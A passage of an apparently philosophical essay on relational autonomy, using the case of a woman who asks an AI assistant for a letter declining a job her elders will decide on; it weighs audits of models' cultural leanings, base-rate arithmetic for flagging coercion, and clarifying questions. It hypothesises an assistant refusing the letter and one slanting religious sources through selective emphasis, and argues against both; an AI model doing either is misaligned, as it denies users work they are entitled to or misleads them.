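The same relationship can strengthen one part of autonomy and weaken another. Imagine that her teacher argues with her about the job for an hour, takes her objections seriously, and then forbids her to go. Her father says she may do as she likes, but he has never asked what she thinks. The teacher does more for her answerability, because she gets practice defending her views, while the father leaves her more power. An assistant that wants to encourage supportive relationships would need to know which kind of support matters more before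 telling her whom to talk to.

### Who judges

The woman knows her family far better than an assistant can, and Khader argues that people who live under unjust norms are often especially good at identifying what is wrong with those norms. But if her upbringing has taught her to distrust her own judgement, it may also affect how she judges that upbringing. Her elders know the tradition well, but they are judging their own conduct. Other members of her community could help, if there are any she trusts.

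Otherwise the assistant will judge, even if only by choosing whom to encourage her to consult. Some evidence of how assistants lean comes from *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026), which put ten dilemmas to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. One came from an eldest child with a career opportunity abroad, whose ageing parents said they would be fine but were visibly struggling. The dilemmas were written in English and eight other languages, and some included a sentence such as "I am from India". Two other language models scored the 840 replies from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist).

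Replies to the English dilemmas averaged 4.23 when the user named no country, 3.05 when the user added "I am from India", and 4.40 when the user added "I am from Germany". Both scoring models also rated the replies for autonomy, but one rated nearly all of them close to the middle of the scale, so Jeripity Venkata used only the other's ratings, which averaged between 4.4 and 4.6 out of 5 for each assistant. The assistants usually advised caution towards a manager who was making a mistake, so they seem to have been more willing to encourage independence from parents than from employers.

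The scoring models had access to each user's country, so the scoring may account for some of the difference between India and Germany. No people checked the scores. Jeripity Venkata also did not define autonomy for the scoring models, so a reply urging the eldest child to leave and a reply helping the child talk to the parents might both have scored highly, although the two differ greatly under relational accounts.

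The comparison with public opinion is less reliable still. Jeripity Venkata reports that the replies were on average 0.76 points more individualist than survey answers from the users' countries. But the survey question used for the eldest child's dilemma was about obedience, and Germany's average on it appears as 5.00, the end of the scale, which could be right only if every German respondent gave the same extreme answer.

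The effect of naming a country is worrying, and it does not depend on the survey figures. A user who writes "I am from India" has not told the assistant whether she wants her parents to decide. The assistant would be responding to a stereotype if it became more deferential after reading this, and to a different stereotype if it ignored the remark and praised independence. Mentioning a religious teacher may have a similar effect, though the audit did not test this.

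*CCD-Bench* (2025) reports a related tendency. When models chose among several legitimate options, all presented in English, they tended to pick those typical of Nordic and Germanic cultures. The paper recommends that advice about a family dispute be "good for their values", meaning the values of the person asking. This doesn't settle how to advise the woman with the job offer, because she may share her parents' values, or hold different ones and obey her parents anyway.

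It seems best to let her judge her father first, because if she is wrong, she can find out from how he behaves and come back. She may never notice a misjudgment by the assistant, since she will see only its suggestion to talk to him or avoid him.

### How to weigh the parts

The job would give the woman an income and a home that her family does not control, but declining it may keep her life in line with what she cares about most. The Stanford Encyclopedia leaves open how Mackenzie's three dimensions combine, including whether one alone can make someone fully autonomous. Whoever designs the assistant's reply therefore has a practical need for the weights Khader demands for the dimensions.

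Even an assistant that tries to write a neutral reply has to weigh the parts, because it must choose their order and length. If a sixty-word letter comes first and a paragraph on work permits follows, she will probably read the paragraph as an afterthought. If three paragraphs on women's rights come before the letter, she will feel that the assistant disapproves of her. Mackenzie could give self-governance priority in deciding whether to interfere, which would support putting the letter first but would not determine how much to say afterwards.

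The assistant can leave more of the weighing to her by mentioning an option once, in a sentence, and dropping it if she doesn't take it up. This won't help a woman who needs to hear something several times before she believes it applies to her.

### What to do in doubt

An example with invented figures shows how much the answer depends on numbers that nobody has. Suppose 1,000 women send an assistant messages like this one, and someone is coercing 50 of them. The assistant checks the wording of each message. The check catches 80 per cent of the coerced women, which is 40, and misses 10. It also wrongly flags 20 per cent of the other 950, which is 190. Only 40 of the 230 women it flags, or about 17 per cent, are coerced.

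A check that correctly classifies four in five women in each group is therefore wrong about more than four in five of the women it flags. Uncoerced women greatly outnumber coerced ones, so the check wrongly flags many more women than it correctly catches. If it were equally accurate but only 5 women in 1,000 faced coercion, it would catch 4 of them and wrongly flag 199 others, so 2 per cent of the flagged women would be coerced.

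How the assistant should respond to a flag depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If it asks every flagged woman one gentle question, it reaches 40 coerced women and bothers 190 others. The question is therefore worth asking if it helps a coerced woman more than about five times as much as it annoys one of the others. Asking all 1,000 women would also reach the remaining 10 coerced women, but it would bother 760 more women who are not coerced, or 76 for each additional coerced woman reached.

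Refusing to write the letter is much harder to justify. It would insult 190 women who wanted a letter, and it might hurt the 40 it was meant to protect, since the people coercing them may punish them if the letter is not sent. Anthropic tells Claude that an unhelpful response is never automatically safe. A refusal would also hide the assistant's mistakes. Khader argues that when people are free to resist a misguided reform, their reasons for resisting are valuable for designing a better one. A woman can object to a question she thinks is unfair, but if the assistant refuses to help, she will probably write the letter herself and nobody will learn why she was annoyed.

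The invented check is probably unrealistically accurate. A contented woman and a frightened one might send exactly the same message, and the frightened woman has more reason to sound contented. If the messages look alike, the check can only flag the same share of both groups. If it flagged 20 per cent of each, it would flag 200 of the 1,000 women, and 10 of those 200 would be coerced, the same 5 per cent as among all 1,000.

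Asking a question can therefore help more than a cleverer check, because the answer is new evidence. Suppose half of the 40 coerced women in the first example answer in a way that shows fear, and so do a tenth of the 190 others, perhaps because they are worried about a parent's health. Of the 39 women who show fear, 20, or about half, are coerced. The assistant could then reasonably tell all 39 how to reach a confidential helpline, since this would do very little harm to the 19 who are not coerced.

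One policy may not suit every setting. Suppose a charity for abused women runs an assistant built on the same model, and 400 of its 1,000 users face coercion. The check would catch 320 of them and wrongly flag 120 others, so nearly three quarters of the flagged women would be coerced. The assistant could reasonably ask more direct questions there, and the charity could instruct it to do so.

A general assistant repeats each mistake with everyone who writes in similar words. Anthropic asks Claude to consider how likely, severe and reversible a harm is, and how many people it affects. For this request, these are reasons to prefer replies that do little harm when they are wrong. They don't justify saying nothing, because an assistant that says nothing fails all 50 coerced women in the first example.

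### Asking her how she wants to decide

Freedman's question for patients is how much they want to know and who should decide. The assistant could similarly ask her, "How would you like to make this decision?" Asking is better than guessing from her country or religion, and it fits *From Autonomy to Sovereignty*, which defends people's authority to choose whether to act alone or with others.

But the woman has already said how the decision will be made, and asking again may suggest that she gave the wrong answer. The doctor had a better reason to ask the Greek patient, because her relatives, not she, had said what she wanted. A woman who is afraid may not dare to answer honestly, and a woman who thinks her views do not count may not see the point of the question. Anthropic wants Claude to ask for clarification when a request is truly ambiguous, and a request for a letter declining a job is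 not ambiguous on its face.

Her message is ambiguous on one point. She says that her parents and her teacher *will* decide, yet she wants to decline now. They may have told her informally that the answer is no. She may expect them to refuse and not have told them about the offer, or she may want to refuse and find it easier to give her elders as the reason.

The assistant could ask, "Have they decided yet, or would it help to ask the employer for more time?" The question takes her way of deciding seriously, because if she really leaves the matter to her elders, the letter should wait until they have settled it. It also gives her a natural chance to say that she hasn't told them, or that she would like to go, and it would look harmless to anyone reading over her shoulder.

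An assistant could ask a version of this question whenever someone wants help declining a job, including a man who is turning one down over the salary. He may also have given up too early, and he can ask for more time or money. If everyone gets the question, the woman has no reason to take it as a comment on her family. The drawback is that most users would get a sentence they don't need.

On Stoljar's account this is not enough, because the woman may answer sincerely and still be unable to see that the rule is false. Oshana would add that an extra week does not give her power over what happens when it ends. The question is useful mainly because it helps the assistant avoid what all six accounts would count as mistakes, such as helping her refuse on behalf of people who have not refused.

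### Drawing on her tradition's own resources

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, one of the education programmes that Meyers described invited women to imagine the lives of women who shared their religion but belonged to a different culture. The programmes did not ask women to judge their lives by foreign standards. Imagining how others live with the same religion can help a woman separate what it requires from what her town expects. If the woman with the job offer believes that her faith forbids an unmarried daughter to live abroad, it may matter to her that devout families elsewhere see no objection.

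Reasons from within the tradition are also more useful to her than reasons from outside it. An assistant's regard for self-direction is unlikely to change her father's mind, but he may change it if a scholar he respects has permitted such work. She could make the case and still accept his answer. In this respect the approach comes closest to removing the choice between autonomy and tradition.

It carries two risks for an assistant. She has not said which religion she belongs to, so an assistant that guessed might attribute to her teacher rules he has never taught. The second risk is selective emphasis. Almost any large tradition contains opinions on both sides, and an assistant that leans towards independence could present the ones that favour going as her tradition's view. Anthropic counts selective emphasis that creates a false impression as deception, but an assistant might select without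 intending to, because its training made some opinions easier to find.

One test would be to imagine the opposite request, in which a second woman from the same community writes that she will accept the job against her elders' wishes and wants help with the letter. An assistant that offers the first woman religious reasons for going should be equally willing to offer the second religious reasons for staying. If the second woman would find this intrusive, the first probably would too. An assistant should therefore wait to be asked before offering religious opinions, while making it easy for her to ask. This is another inference, and a reformer who cares more about ending an unjust rule than about treating the two women alike could reject it.

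The programmes also brought women together, which a conversation with an assistant does not do. A woman who changes her mind alone, after reading an assistant's summary of the scholars, may have nobody in her town who will support her. The assistant can help by suggesting that she look for an aunt, a cousin or another teacher who already shares her new view.

A reply that takes account of these points might read as follows:

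> Here is a letter declining the offer, which you can send when you're ready. You said your parents and your teacher will decide. In case they haven't yet, I also wrote a short note asking Ms Bakker to hold the offer until the end of next week. If it would help them, I can write a page on what the job involves, such as the hours, the housing and how often you could come home.

The woman can ignore everything but the letter without explaining herself. Asking for another week leaves both answers open, whereas a refusal may be final. If her elders said no on Friday, she sends the letter and has lost a few seconds reading the rest. If they have not heard about the offer, she can use the page about hours and housing to raise it, and decide whether to add a line at the bottom about what she would like.
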